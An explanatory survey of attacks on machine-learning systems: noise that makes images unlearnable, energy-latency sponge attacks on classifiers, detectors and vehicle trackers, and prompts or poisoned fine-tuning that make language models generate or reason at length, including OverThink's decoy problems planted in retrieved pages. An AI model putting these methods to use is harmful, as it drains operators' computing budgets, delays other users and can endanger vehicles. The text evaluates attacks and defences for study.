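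The publisher can compute separate noise for each image or one pattern for each class. A class pattern takes less work, but it is easier to discover. Yu and colleagues point out that a trainer who obtains the original of one altered image could subtract the pattern from all the others in that class.

Huang and colleagues tested both versions of the noise on CIFAR-10, a dataset of photographs in ten categories. A ResNet-18 network trained on clean images classified 94.8% of clean test images correctly. Training on images that each had separate noise reduced this to 19.9%, and using one noise pattern per class reduced it to 16.4%. Random guessing would give 10%. The noise also worked on three networks other than the one used to generate it, although VGG-11, the oldest design, still reached 29% with separate noise.

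They also protected 50 people in a face dataset of 10,575. The trained model recognised unaltered pictures of those 50 people 16% of the time, compared with 86% for everyone else. But it was still fairly accurate at detecting whether two pictures showed the same protected person, because pictures of the other 10,525 people provided enough data for it to learn how to compare faces.

### Noise that maximises the error

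Fowl and colleagues did the opposite. They trained a model on clean images, fixed its parameters, and then altered each image to make that model's error as large as possible:

choose *δ* to maximise *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *y*), with *θ* fixed and no value in *δ* larger than *ε*

The publisher releases adversarial examples, which are normally used to fool a finished model, as training data with their correct labels. Computing them requires a model already trained on clean data, but the publisher does not have to retrain it during the calculation. Training a new ResNet-18 on these examples instead of clean CIFAR-10 images lowered its accuracy from 94.6% to 6.3%, below the 10% expected from random guessing.

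Huang and colleagues had found that adding error-maximising noise to individual images did not stop a network from learning. They adjusted each image 20 times, whereas Fowl and colleagues adjusted each one 250 times and allowed for the random cropping and flipping that trainers often apply. These differences may explain the conflicting results.

An accuracy below 10% means that the network has learned something systematic. Suppose the publisher alters pictures of dogs until the fixed model classifies them as cats. The alterations contain patterns that help to recognise cats, but the pictures are still labelled "dog". A network trained on them classifies clean pictures of cats as dogs. When Fowl and colleagues replaced each label with the class that the fixed model assigned to the altered picture, accuracy rose from 6% to 76%. A trainer could not normally relabel the pictures this way, because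 it requires the publisher's model.

Directing each class towards one chosen wrong class mattered more on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories. Doing so cut accuracy from 66.6% to 1.5%, while the attack without chosen classes cut it only to 36.6%.

### The shortcut explanation

The two methods have opposite objectives, but both produce noise that is easy to sort by class. Yu and colleagues trained a linear model, which can only add up weighted pixel values, to predict each image's label from its noise alone. Its accuracy was 100% on the error-minimising noise and at least 91.5% on the error-maximising noise, but only 49.9% on the clean images. Their explanation is that the noise gives the network a shortcut. The network learns to predict the label from the noise and makes little use of the picture's content, so the shortcut fails on clean test images, which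 do not contain the noise.

Such faint noise can outweigh the picture it is added to. A CIFAR-10 image, for example, has 3,072 colour values. Suppose a class pattern raises or lowers each value by 6, and a linear model adds the values the pattern raises and subtracts those it lowers. The pattern then contributes 6 × 3,072, or about 18,400, to the total. If the picture's values varied independently by about 60 around their average, they would contribute only about 60 × √3,072, or 3,300, because most of the variation would cancel out. Neighbouring pixels in real photographs vary together, so the pattern's true advantage is less predictable.

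To test whether linear separability alone can make data unlearnable, Yu and colleagues made noise without using any images or models. They gave each class its own region of random values, enlarged each value into a small square patch, and scaled the result down until it was hard to see. Training on CIFAR-10 images with this noise reduced ResNet-18's accuracy to 13.5%. Generating the noise took under three seconds, compared with nearly an hour for error-minimising noise. Linear separability is therefore enough, provided that the pattern survives cropping and flipping, which the patches were meant to ensure.

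The noise does not have to be linearly separable by class, however. Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023), in *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, found a counterexample in autoregressive noise, in which a formula computes each value from its neighbours. A linear model could sort only 39.6% of this noise by class, yet a network trained on the altered images had just 13.8% accuracy. A small convolutional network can separate the noise easily, so the requirement may instead be that the noise is easier for a network to learn than the pictures are.

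### Altering only part of the data

A single publisher rarely controls a whole training set. The table shows Huang and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 when they altered only some of the images, using different noise for each altered image.

| Share of images altered | Accuracy after training on all images | Accuracy after training on the clean images alone |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 94.4% | 93.8% |
| 40% | 93.1% | 92.6% |
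| 60% | 91.9% | 89.8% |
| 80% | 86.9% | 84.3% |
| 100% | 19.9% | Not applicable |

A model trained on a dataset in which 80% of the images are altered is still useful, so the method fails as an attack on the model's users unless the publisher controls nearly all the training data. It works better as protection for the data, because adding the altered images to the unaltered ones raises the model's accuracy by only 0.5 to 2.6 percentage points. A company that copies the protected images gains little from them, but including them also does little harm, so the company has no strong reason to stop copying.

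With some methods, the altered images slightly reduce accuracy when mixed with clean ones. Fowl and colleagues' noise reduced accuracy from 92.5% to 92.2% when half of the images were clean. BAIT, the method in *When Priors Backfire* (2026), also reduced accuracy slightly when it altered 10% to 30% of the data.

### Removing or ignoring the noise

A trainer who suspects that data are unlearnable can use adversarial training. At each step, the trainer makes the small change to each image that most increases the model's current error, then trains the model on the changed images with their original labels. The model learns to ignore small patterns, including those the publisher added.

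*Better Safe Than Sorry* (2021) gives this defence a theoretical guarantee. The main idea is short. If the altered image *x*′ differs from the original *x* by at most *ε*, then *x* is one of the images that the trainer could reach from *x*′, so

*L*(*x*) ≤ maximum of *L*(*x*′ + *d*) over all changes *d* no larger than *ε*

Adversarial training reduces the model's highest loss on any image within a chosen distance of the altered image. The loss on the original image cannot be higher than that maximum, as long as the publisher's change was no larger than the chosen distance.

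Sandoval-Segura and colleagues compared adversarial training with their own method, orthogonal projection. They train a linear model to predict the class from the altered images, which yields one set of pixel weights per class. If *Q* holds these directions, adjusted to be perpendicular and of length one, the cleaned images are

*X*(clean) = *X* − *QQ*ᵀ*X*

This removes the part of each image that a linear model finds most predictive. The table shows ResNet-18's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images.

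| Training images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Orthogonal projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 94.4% | 87.2% | 90.2% |
| Error-minimising noise, separate for each image | 24.6% | 85.6% | 65.2% |
| Error-minimising noise, one pattern per class | 14.5% | 85.6% | 90.0% |
| Error-maximising noise with a chosen wrong class | 8.0% | 85.3% | 14.7% |
| Autoregressive noise | 13.8% | 84.1% | 13.0% |
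| One strongly altered pixel, the same throughout a class | 15.4% | 11.8% | 87.9% |
| One altered pixel plus error-minimising class patterns | 20.1% | 12.2% | 39.4% |

Projection works best against class patterns. Adversarial training handles every kind of small noise but fails when a single pixel changes by more than the limit. Neither method works well against the combination in the last row.

Adversarial training also takes much more computation and makes a model less accurate even on unaltered data. Fowl and colleagues cite a fall in accuracy from 76% to 48% for a larger network on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training on 50,000 altered images reaches 85.6% accuracy, close to the 84.3% that Huang and colleagues obtained with ordinary training on 10,000 clean images. By that rough comparison, the publisher still withholds most of the data's value.

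Publishers can design noise to withstand adversarial training. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) adds a third step to Huang and colleagues' nested optimisation problem, so that the loss stays low even after the trainer has changed the images to increase it. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues still recovered 87.1% accuracy from such data by changing the settings of adversarial training.

Compression takes much less computation. *Image Shortcut Squeezing* (Liu, Zhao and Larson, 2023) tested simple operations such as JPEG compression and conversion to greyscale against 12 ways of making data unlearnable. These operations restored accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 81.7% on average. The best operation depended on the kind of model that had produced the noise, but a trainer with a few hundred clean test images could try several and keep the one that works. Stronger noise designed to withstand compression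 did not solve the publisher's problem. Ordinary data augmentation, such as blending images or cutting out parts of them, is less effective. Huang and colleagues reached at most 58.5% with it.

### Useful features in an inaccurate model

A network trained on unlearnable data can have low accuracy and still have learned useful features from the pictures. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues froze all but the final layer of such networks and retrained that layer, which weighs the features the other layers extract, on 5,000 clean images. Accuracy reached 70% with error-maximising noise, compared with 36% for a network with random parameters. It reached only 40% with error-minimising noise and 34% with error-minimising class patterns, so those two methods do seem to prevent most useful learning.

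The 70% result matters more for privacy than as a way around the protection. In Fowl and colleagues' experiments, a network trained from scratch on a clean tenth of CIFAR-10, also 5,000 images, reached 82% accuracy, so a trainer with that many clean images would do better to discard the altered ones. But an owner who wants to keep all information from their pictures out of a model cannot rely on testing the model's accuracy.

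### Published pictures cannot be updated

Once a trainer has copied a picture, the publisher cannot change the noise in it, but the trainer can choose a new method years later. *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) argues that this rules out an arms race. A new kind of noise can protect only new pictures, and the trainer can ignore those and use the old ones. The old pictures remain useful because faces change slowly enough for pictures taken at 20 to identify people at 30.

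Researchers tested Fawkes, a tool with over 500,000 downloads, and a similar tool called LowKey. Both alter a person's pictures so that a face recognition system associates the person with the wrong features. Against one standard model, the tools raised the error rate for protected users from 8% to between 55% and 77%. The researchers then ran the tools on public pictures of other people and trained the model to treat the altered and original versions alike. Its error rate for protected users fell to the rate for an average user.

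A trainer who knows nothing about the tools can wait for newer models that defeat them. Fawkes appeared in July 2020 and failed against MagFace, a face recognition model released in March 2021. LowKey worked against MagFace but failed against a model that the researchers adapted from OpenAI's CLIP, which came out in the same month as LowKey. Updating the tool did not reliably restore protection. A later version of Fawkes completely defeated one model when a user had altered every picture with it, but the model's error rate was only 6% when half of the pictures came from the older version.

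The experiments used tidy collections of celebrity pictures, which may have made recognition easier. They also favoured the user, because every picture online was assumed to be altered. Recognition systems compare a new picture with stored ones and return the name attached to the closest match, so a single unaltered picture can undo much of the protection. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that people need legislation, and warn that some who trust the tools may publish pictures they would otherwise have kept private.

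The argument is strongest for faces, which stay identifiable for decades. A publisher whose data lose their value within a year or two might accept protection that eventually fails.

### Guarantees, text and generative models

Several researchers have tried to replace experimental evidence with proof. *Provably Unlearnable Data Examples* (2024) calculates an upper limit on the accuracy a model can reach after training on the protected data. It uses parametric smoothing, which examines how a model behaves when its parameters change at random. This limit covers only models close to the one examined, and a trainer may use a quite different model.

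*Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) instead tries to raise the Bayes error, the error rate that even the best possible classifier cannot avoid. If 70% of the examples with a certain appearance are cats and 30% are dogs, every classifier will be wrong about at least 30% of them. The method's developers consider the need to alter all of the training data the main weakness of earlier methods, so they want theirs to work even when the publisher alters only a small part of it.

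A proof about the Bayes error can show only a limited effect, though, if people can still recognise the altered pictures. Human vision is then a classifier that makes few errors on them, so the true Bayes error cannot have risen far. A trainer whose model classifies pictures more as people do may therefore avoid much of the effect.

Text is harder to protect invisibly than images, because words, unlike pixels, cannot be changed by tiny amounts. For data that pair images with text, *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (2026) describes a method that adds noise to the image and trigger words to the text, and optimises the noise and trigger words together.

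For generative models, the publisher wants the model to produce poor or misleading output. According to *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (2026), the protection may lower the quality of generated images or prevent someone from adapting a model to a particular person or style. *When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?* (2025) studied protection against textual inversion, a technique that teaches an image generator a new concept from a few pictures. It found that strong JPEG compression weakens this protection too, by replacing the calculated noise with something close to random error, which is much less harmful to training.

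## Inputs that raise the computation spent on each prediction

A model can become much less useful even if its answers are all correct, because each answer takes too long or drains the battery of the device that computes it. Energy-latency attacks can cause this with inputs of ordinary size. They exploit the gap between the computation a model normally uses on an input and the most it can use. This gap is far wider for some kinds of model than for others.

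### Why inputs of the same size differ in cost

In many neural networks, a neuron outputs zero whenever the weighted sum of its inputs is negative, a rule called ReLU. Some specialised chips skip multiplications by zero because they don't affect the result. An input that makes more neurons output nonzero values therefore makes these chips do more multiplications. *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* (Cinà, Demontis and colleagues, 2022) cites a measurement that 44% of a network's operations, on average, involve zeros. Ordinary graphics processors generally don't skip scattered zeros, according to the survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), so such inputs add computation mainly on specialised hardware.

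The number of tokens in a language model's input depends on spelling. In *Sponge Examples*, Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2020) give the example of "Athazagoraphobia", which common English vocabularies split into 4 tokens. One typing error raises the count to 7, and replacing every second letter with a slash raises it to 16, although the text is 16 characters long each time. Output length varies even more, and each output token requires another run through the model.

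Other differences in computation come from design choices. Some networks stop early on easy inputs, and object detectors do extra work after the network has run, depending on how many objects the network proposes.

### How the search for sponge examples works

Shumailov and colleagues introduced sponge examples in 2020 and published the work at a conference in 2021. They start from the energy a chip uses on an input:

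energy = (static power + dynamic power) × time

The chip draws static power whenever it is on and dynamic power when its circuits are active. An input can therefore raise the energy by keeping more circuits busy or by making the computation last longer. The main search method is a genetic algorithm:

1. Start with a pool of random sentences or images.
2. Run each one through the model and record its cost.
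3. Keep the most expensive 10% as parents.
4. Join the left part of one parent sentence to the right part of another, or mix the pixels of two parent images, then change some words or pixels at random.
5. Repeat from step 2 with the new pool.

A white-box attacker estimates the computation an input needs by counting operations inside the network, while a black-box attacker can only measure the time or energy each query takes. Shumailov and colleagues also consider a "blind" attacker, who can't measure anything and reuses sponge examples found on a different model.

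For images, a white-box attacker can use gradients instead, adjusting the pixels to maximise

Σ ‖*a*ₗ‖

where *a*ₗ holds the outputs of all the neurons in layer *l* and ‖*a*ₗ‖ is their overall size. Text is made of separate tokens, so an attacker can't adjust it in tiny steps this way.

The table shows the energy a graphics processor used in the white-box tests on language models, relative to natural text of the same length.

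| Task | Input length | Random text | Sponge example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | 50 | 1.9× | 2.1× |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to | 50 | 13.5× | 26.6× |
| English to French translation | 15 | 2.7× | 4.3× |
| English to German translation (2016 model) | 15 | 1.6× | 27.8× |
| English to German translation (2018 model) | 15 | 1.4× | 30.8× |
| English to Russian translation | 15 | 2.8× | 26.4× |

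Random text takes more computation than natural text because it splits into more tokens, so an attacker can modestly increase computation without any search. The search made the most difference in translation into German, where it found short inputs that produced very long outputs. But long outputs can't explain the result for pronouns, because the model in that test, RoBERTa, doesn't generate text.

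In the blind attack, sponge examples found on one English-to-German model raised the time or energy used by three other translation models by 1.6 to 3.3 times, compared with 26 to 43 times on the original model.

### Why image classifiers suffer less

Sponge images raised the energy use of image classifiers by only 1% to 3%. These models crop or rescale every picture to a fixed size and process it once, so the attacker can't add steps and can only reduce the number of zeros in the computation.

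Attackers also gain little from images that reduce the number of zeros a chip can skip. In Shumailov and colleagues' simulation of a chip that skips zeros, natural images on the classifier ResNet-18 already used 87% of the energy a chip without this feature would need. An image that produced no zeros could therefore raise energy use by at most about 15%. The best sponge images raised it by 3%, which is too little to observe reliably on a real graphics processor.

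Later work suggests that searching for such images is unnecessary. *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks* (2024) studied how uniform areas in a picture affect the number of active neurons, and used the findings to design simpler inputs that worked about as well and took a fraction of the computing time to produce. Gu and colleagues also report that the developers of SkipSponge, a related attack, could not reproduce the original vision results. They measured an increase of at most about 3%, although that is the top of the range that Shumailov and colleagues reported.

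Spiking neural networks give attackers more room to raise computation, because their neurons send pulses and the hardware does work for each pulse. In *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026), Gu and colleagues report an attack that increased pulse-triggered operations by 1.5 to 2.6 times while leaving at least 98% of predictions unchanged. They estimated energy use from the number of operations and did not measure it on a chip.

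### The 6,000-fold slowdown

Shumailov and colleagues also attacked Microsoft's Azure translation service, without knowing anything about the model behind it. They fixed the input at 50 characters, used a pool of 500 texts, and ran the genetic algorithm for 50 rounds, scoring each text by its response time. All four runs found texts that took much longer than normal. The slowest took about 6 seconds, compared with an average of 1 millisecond for natural text.

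The 6,000-fold figure compares the slowest text found with an average, and it depends heavily on that average being very small. If natural text had taken 10 milliseconds on average, the same 6 seconds would have been a 600-fold slowdown. Six seconds is still a striking delay for 50 characters of input. Much of the delay is probably because some of the translations were thousands of characters long.

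The experiment measured only time. Shumailov and colleagues could not see how much energy Azure used, although they suggest that it also rose by a factor in the thousands. *Inducing Overthink* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) repeats the figure as an increase in both energy use and latency, although only latency was measured.

Azure's response times also rose and fell during the search, unlike those of the researchers' own machines. The researchers suspect that Azure stored earlier translations, so a text that was slow to translate the first time was fast when they sent it again. If so, an attacker would have to keep finding new slow texts.

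The researchers sent one text at a time to limit the disruption, so the test does not show whether other customers had to wait. On a modern language model server, other customers might hardly notice a delay. Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* that normal users waited only about 3% to 6% longer for the first token when at least half of the requests came from a long-output attack.

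### Networks that stop early

An early-exit network has extra classifiers partway through. If one of them is confident enough, the network returns its answer and skips the remaining layers. Suppose the first exit takes 20% of the full computation and 90% of ordinary images leave there, while the rest go through the whole network. The average cost is then

0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.28

of the full computation. An attacker who keeps every image from leaving early raises this to 1, or about 3.6 times as much. The attacker can't go further, because the full network is the most the model can run.

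DeepSloth, an attack published by Hong and colleagues in 2021, alters images to keep the early classifiers' confidence too low for the network to stop early. Gu and colleagues report that it eliminated 90% to 100% of the benefit of early exits. The white-box version also reduced accuracy by 75% to 99%.

Hong and colleagues also tested a network split between a small device and the cloud, which sends only the harder images to the cloud. The attack sent 96% of CIFAR-10 images and almost all Tiny ImageNet images there. The average response time rose to about 11 milliseconds, from 0.5 on CIFAR-10 (a 22-fold increase) and from 7.4 on Tiny ImageNet (a 1.5-fold increase). The paper's headline range of 1.5 to 5 times compares the added delay with the 2 milliseconds the attacker takes to alter each image, not with the original response time.

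Other attacks increase computation without changing the prediction. DeSparsify targets image models that save work by discarding unimportant parts of a picture, and makes them keep everything, which raises the computation by 44% to 100%. Attacks meant to make an early-exit language model misclassify text also slow it down as a side effect, because they make its early classifiers less certain.

### Detectors that remove duplicate boxes

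An object detector usually proposes several overlapping boxes for each object. A step called non-maximum suppression (NMS) keeps the most confident box and deletes others that overlap it too much. With *n* candidate boxes, NMS may compare up to *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs.

Phantom Sponges exploits this step with a single noise pattern that works on many images. The pattern creates a large number of false candidates, but the detector still finds the real objects. A follow-up attack reduced the overlap between the false boxes and increased NMS time by up to 550% on a small version of the YOLOv5 detector.

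The effect on the whole detector can be much smaller. Groundswell, a similar attack, increased the number of candidates from 101 to about 19,000, which multiplies the possible pairs by about 35,000, but the total time per image rose only from 15.2 to 41.4 milliseconds. The detector also lost 82% of the objects it had found before the attack. A gentler setting preserved 64% of them but raised the time to only 24 milliseconds, within the 30 milliseconds that Groundswell's developers allow for a self-driving car.

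An independent evaluation called EVADE casts doubt on how well these attacks work in practice. According to Gu and colleagues, it tested Phantom Sponges and three other attacks on 15 versions of YOLO. Attacks made for one version or size of YOLO did not work on another, and the universal noise patterns failed even when moved from one set of driving images to another.

EVADE also found that modern detectors limit how many candidates reach NMS, to 25,000 in YOLOv5 and 8,000 in YOLOv8. Its calculations suggest that, with these limits, no attack could cause a delay of even 100 milliseconds on a GPU. On a CPU, delays could still reach 2 seconds for YOLOv5 but would stay below half a second for YOLOv8. These conclusions come from timing NMS on artificial boxes, so they are less direct than the tests of whether attacks transfer.

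### From the detector to the vehicle

A car's software has to follow objects as well as detect them. A tracker typically compares every object it is following with every new detection and keeps tracking an object for some time after it disappears, so false detections accumulate from frame to frame.

SlowTrack attacks this stage. On a Jetson AGX Orin, a small computer for robots and vehicles, it increased the average number of tracked objects from 20.5 to 1,678 and the tracking time from 3.3 to 140 milliseconds. A camera running at 30 frames per second would capture four more frames in that time. In a driving simulator, about 95% of runs ended in a crash, compared with about 30% under earlier attacks. But SlowTrack also reduced a standard tracking accuracy score on the Jetson from 57 to 1, so false objects may have contributed to the crashes as much as the delay did.

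Newer detectors that don't use NMS are still vulnerable at the tracking stage. TrackFlood attacks them with noise that changes each colour value by at most 8 out of 255. With one common tracker, this increased the total time by 9% to 47% but never made the system miss its 33-millisecond deadline. With changes of up to 32, the total time rose by a factor of up to 13.5 and the system missed every deadline, but noise that strong is much easier to see.

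Cars that share sensor data by radio can be attacked through the messages they receive. CP-FREEZER increased the processing time for each frame more than 90-fold, to over 3 seconds, and succeeded in every trial on a test system with real vehicles. The attacker must be able to send messages that the victim's car will accept.

### When a language model describes the picture

Image classifiers are hard to slow down because they don't generate text. Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in text, have the same variable output length that makes translation models vulnerable. *Seeing at the Edge* (Liao, Kondle and colleagues, 2026) measured a small vision-language model on a Raspberry Pi 5 and a Jetson Orin Nano Super, and found that at typical answer lengths, generating the answer took far more energy than processing the image. An attacker who controls only the picture can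 therefore try to make the answer longer, which *ChronoPatch* (2026) attempts without access to the model's internals.

The same measurements suggest that an attack could make the chosen hardware less efficient than the alternative. The Jetson's graphics processor used less energy for answers of up to about 40 tokens, and the Raspberry Pi's add-on accelerator used less for longer ones. A designer who expected short answers would pick the Jetson, which uses more energy than the Raspberry Pi's accelerator when an attacker makes the answers long.

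Video is harder to attack in real time. *VidDoS* (2026) points out that video models combine information from many frames, which filters out noise added to any one of them, and that an attacker has no time to calculate new noise for each input when a car is moving. Its attack therefore uses one pattern prepared in advance.

### Planting high energy use during training

Sponge examples have to be sent one after another. Sponge poisoning instead changes the model during training so that it uses more energy on every input, including those from legitimate users. Cinà and colleagues assume that the victim has outsourced the training, or that the model comes from federated learning and the attacker controls some of the updates. The attacker minimises

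Σ *L*(*x*, *y*, *θ*) over all the training data − *λ* Σ *E*(*x*, *θ*) over the attacker's share

where *L* is the usual training loss, *E* estimates energy use and *λ* determines how much the attacker cares about energy compared with accuracy.

The attacker wants as many neurons as possible to fire, even weakly, because a chip can skip only exact zeros. For this reason Cinà and colleagues reject the measure that Shumailov and colleagues used for images. By that measure, one neuron with an output of 10 counts as much as 10,000 neurons with outputs of 0.1, although the 10,000 prevent far more skipping. Their own measure adds up, over all neurons,

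*a*² / (*a*² + *σ*)

where *a* is a neuron's output and *σ* is a small constant. If *σ* is 0.0001, a silent neuron counts as 0, a neuron with an output of 0.1 counts as 0.99, and one with an output of 10 counts as almost exactly 1. Training also normally penalises large parameters, and this measure avoids that conflict because weak activity is enough.

Gu and colleagues report that an attacker who controlled 5% to 15% of the updates increased energy consumption on a simulated chip by up to 57%, while accuracy fell by no more than 3 percentage points. SkipSponge directly alters the parameters of a trained model, using less than 1% of the training data, and increased energy consumption by 1.4% to 13.1%. A backdoor variant increases energy consumption only when the input contains a trigger.

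A customer who tests only the delivered model's accuracy is unlikely to notice this attack, though they would probably notice poisoning that makes the model inaccurate on most inputs. Measuring energy use would help, but an attacker who knows the customer's energy limit can train the model to stay just below it. Cinà and colleagues show that further training with the sign of *E* reversed can reduce energy use again, but they consider this too computationally demanding for most users. Someone who outsourced training for lack of computing power is especially unlikely to be able to do it.

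### Limits on work, and who pays for them

Shumailov and colleagues propose that operators measure the time or energy that natural inputs need, set a limit, and return an error for any input that exceeds it. Suppose the average request takes 1 unit of work and 99% take less than 8. With a limit of 8 units, an attacker can get at most eight times the average work out of a request, but 1 in 100 legitimate requests fails. Specialists would probably reach the limit more often than other users, because uncommon technical terms split into more tokens.

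The limit also has to apply before NMS if it is to reduce the work NMS does. EVADE's main remedy was to reduce the number of detections YOLO returns from 300 to 10, but YOLO applies this limit after NMS, so NMS does the same amount of work. The lower limit gives the tracker some protection but loses real detections, with the count on unattacked images falling from 6 to 5. Even with a per-frame limit, false objects can accumulate over time. A tracker that receives up to 300 detections per frame and keeps each for 30 frames could end up following 9,000 objects.

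Real-time systems can't simply return an error, so Shumailov and colleagues recommend designing them for the worst case. In the early-exit example, that means buying hardware for the full network rather than 28% of it, which removes most of the reason to use early exits. A car also needs a fallback, such as slowing to a stop in its lane and alerting the driver. This may prevent a crash, but it lets an attacker stop the car at will.

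Adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked inputs, has a poor record against slowdown attacks. Gu and colleagues report that WAFFLE, a study of early-exit language models, found that it failed to prevent slowdowns. It can also make a model less accurate on ordinary input, as it did for image classifiers tested on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures. In WAFFLE, cleaning up the text first worked better, for instance by having a chatbot rewrite it, but every legitimate request then has to wait for a second model.

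Rate limits alone don't solve the problem, because each sponge example does more damage than a normal request. They are more useful against the search that produces sponge examples, which took about 200,000 queries in the Azure experiments. Cinà and colleagues point to defences that store past queries and block users who send many similar ones. Those defences don't work against sponge poisoning, where the requests that use extra computation come from legitimate users.

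## Prompts that make language models generate at length, and attacks on the servers that run them

An attacker can make a language model use far more computation than usual by prompting it to write a longer answer or reason for longer before answering. The effect on other users depends on the server, which shares its processors and memory among many requests. A prompt that makes one answer thirty times longer may only add to the operator's bill, while a few ordinary-looking requests can delay the whole queue if they arrive when memory is almost full.

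### Measuring the extra work

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningBomb*, approximate what one request costs the provider as

cost ≈ *κ* × (*P* + *R* + *A*)

where *P* is the number of tokens in the prompt, *R* the number in the model's reasoning, *A* the number in its final answer, and *κ* the cost per token. The attacker looks for the prompt with the highest expected cost. An attacker who can't see the cost can measure the length of the response or the time it takes.

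Liu and colleagues define amplification as (*R* + *A*)/*P*, the number of tokens the model writes for each token it receives. They argue that the best attack is the shortest prompt that makes the model write as much as the operator allows, because it has the highest amplification and therefore costs the provider most. Their formula does not support the claim about cost. If the limit is 32,000 tokens, a 60-token prompt that reaches it has an amplification of 533, compared with 85 for a 375-token prompt, but the longer prompt costs the provider slightly more because the model also has to read it. Short prompts mainly help attackers who pay by the token or want to avoid filters that look for long inputs. Comparing the cost of an attack with that of an ordinary request gives a better idea of the damage.

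### Stopping a model from ending its answer

If the end-of-sequence token has probability *p* at every step, the average answer is about 1/*p* tokens long. A probability of 1% gives an average of 100 tokens, and 0.01% gives 10,000, unless the operator's limit cuts the answer off first.

In *An Engorgio Prompt Makes Large Language Model Babble on* (2024), Dong, Zhang and colleagues describe Engorgio, an attack that lowers the probability that a model will end its answer. The attacker has white-box access and uses gradients to adjust the numbers that represent the prompt. Answers averaged 2,048 tokens on the small model OPT-125M, 1,951 on OPT-1.3B and 1,013 on GPT2-large, at or near each model's maximum length. Many services put their own instructions before the user's text. Engorgio still worked well when the attacker knew these instructions and included them in the search for a prompt, but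 less well when the attacker didn't know them.

The attack does much worse without access to the model's internals. When Liu and colleagues sent Engorgio prompts of three lengths to ten larger models, the average responses were between 282 and 731 tokens. The same models averaged 1,158 tokens when asked short factual questions. The prompts are also gibberish, and an input filter caught all of them.

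An attacker who controls some of the fine-tuning data can train a model to keep generating text. In *Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks against Large Language Models*, Gao and colleagues (2024) did this to GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini with a single poisoned example. The attack cost less than a dollar through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The poisoned models repeated themselves until they reached the limit of about 16,000 tokens, compared with about 500 tokens before poisoning. Anyone who tried such a model would probably notice the repetition quickly, unless the attacker made it occur only in response to a trigger.

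### Decoy problems in retrieved text

Attackers can also make reasoning models do extra work that the user never sees. In OverThink, an indirect prompt injection attack that Kumar and colleagues published in 2025, a third party plants a difficult but irrelevant problem in a web page or document that the model will retrieve. The model then works on this problem as well as the user's question. The user may still get a correct answer and notice only a longer wait or a larger bill.

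Liu and colleagues tested a version of this attack with prompts that averaged 1,355 tokens. MiniMax-M2 wrote 31,498 tokens on average, compared with 947 for short factual questions, but DeepSeek-R1 wrote 1,067, compared with 791. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2, which do not write out their reasoning first, averaged 100 and 58 tokens. Output length could also vary widely between runs of the same prompt. Qwen3-32B averaged 2,555 tokens, with a typical spread of plus or minus 2,257.

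### Searching for questions that prolong reasoning

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkTrap*, search for short prompts that produce long responses, using nothing but the length of each response as a guide. The search works as follows:

1. A search program proposes several lists of 20 numbers.
2. A fixed random formula expands each list into the numerical representation of a 20-token prompt.
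3. The attacker replaces each token's representation with the closest real token in an open model's vocabulary.
4. The attacker sends the resulting prompts to the target and records the length of each response.
5. The program moves its proposals towards the lists that produced the longest responses, and the process repeats.

The short lists make the search manageable. If a model represents each token with 4,096 numbers, it represents a 20-token prompt with 81,920, far too many to explore one query at a time.

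Li and colleagues tested ThinkTrap on eight models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, and cut responses off at 4,096 tokens. On four of the models, the search found a prompt that reached this limit within a total of 10,000 output tokens, which cost about 2 cents on DeepSeek-R1 and 10 cents on Gemini. That total is enough for only two responses of that length and a few short ones, so earlier responses could hardly have guided the search much. Strange 20-token prompts may often produce long responses from these models even without a search.

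*Inducing Overthink*, by Shuqiang Wang and colleagues, describes an attack that uses readable mathematics problems that make no sense. The attack splits problems into premises and a question, then uses a genetic algorithm to exchange questions between problems and to swap, delete or add premises. The algorithm favours versions that make the model write at length and use many words that suggest hesitation or self-correction. With a pool of 10 problems and 5 rounds, the search takes about 60 queries.

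The hesitation score makes the search more effective. On MATH, a collection of competition problems, responses averaged 18,315 tokens when hesitation counted for 30% of the score, compared with 6,258 when the score used length alone.

The researchers' headline result is that the attack made DeepSeek-R1's longest response to MATH problems 26.1 times as long, increasing it from 467 tokens to 12,206. Its average response grew by almost as much, from 355 tokens to 8,817. Qwen3-Thinking averaged even more under attack, 13,007 tokens, but this was only 3.6 times its normal length because it already averaged 3,618 on the original problems. On SVAMP, a set of simpler problems, Gemini 2.5 Flash's responses grew only from 455 tokens to 594.

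An attacker can run most of this search on their own computer. Problems developed on the small open model Qwen3-14B made other models' responses to SVAMP problems 2.3 to 8.1 times longer. ThinkTrap's prompts transferred less well. Those found on a small Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output mostly produced fewer than 800 tokens on unrelated models and on other versions of Llama. They often produced longer responses on other models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, which suggests that the weakness comes from this later training and not from the Llama architecture.

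### Predicting the length instead of waiting for it

A search that measures real responses slows down as it finds prompts that produce longer ones, because the attacker has to wait for each response to finish before trying the next prompt. Liu and colleagues recorded waits of 23 to 191 seconds on a server with eight data-centre processors.

The ReasoningBomb attack predicts how long a model's reasoning would be, so the model doesn't have to answer the prompt. An open model reads the prompt, and a small network estimates the length from that model's internal state. The attacker uses these estimates to train another language model, by reinforcement learning, to write short puzzles that lead to long reasoning. A penalty keeps the puzzles close to ordinary language. The training also rewards variety, because without that reward the model wrote almost the same puzzle every time.

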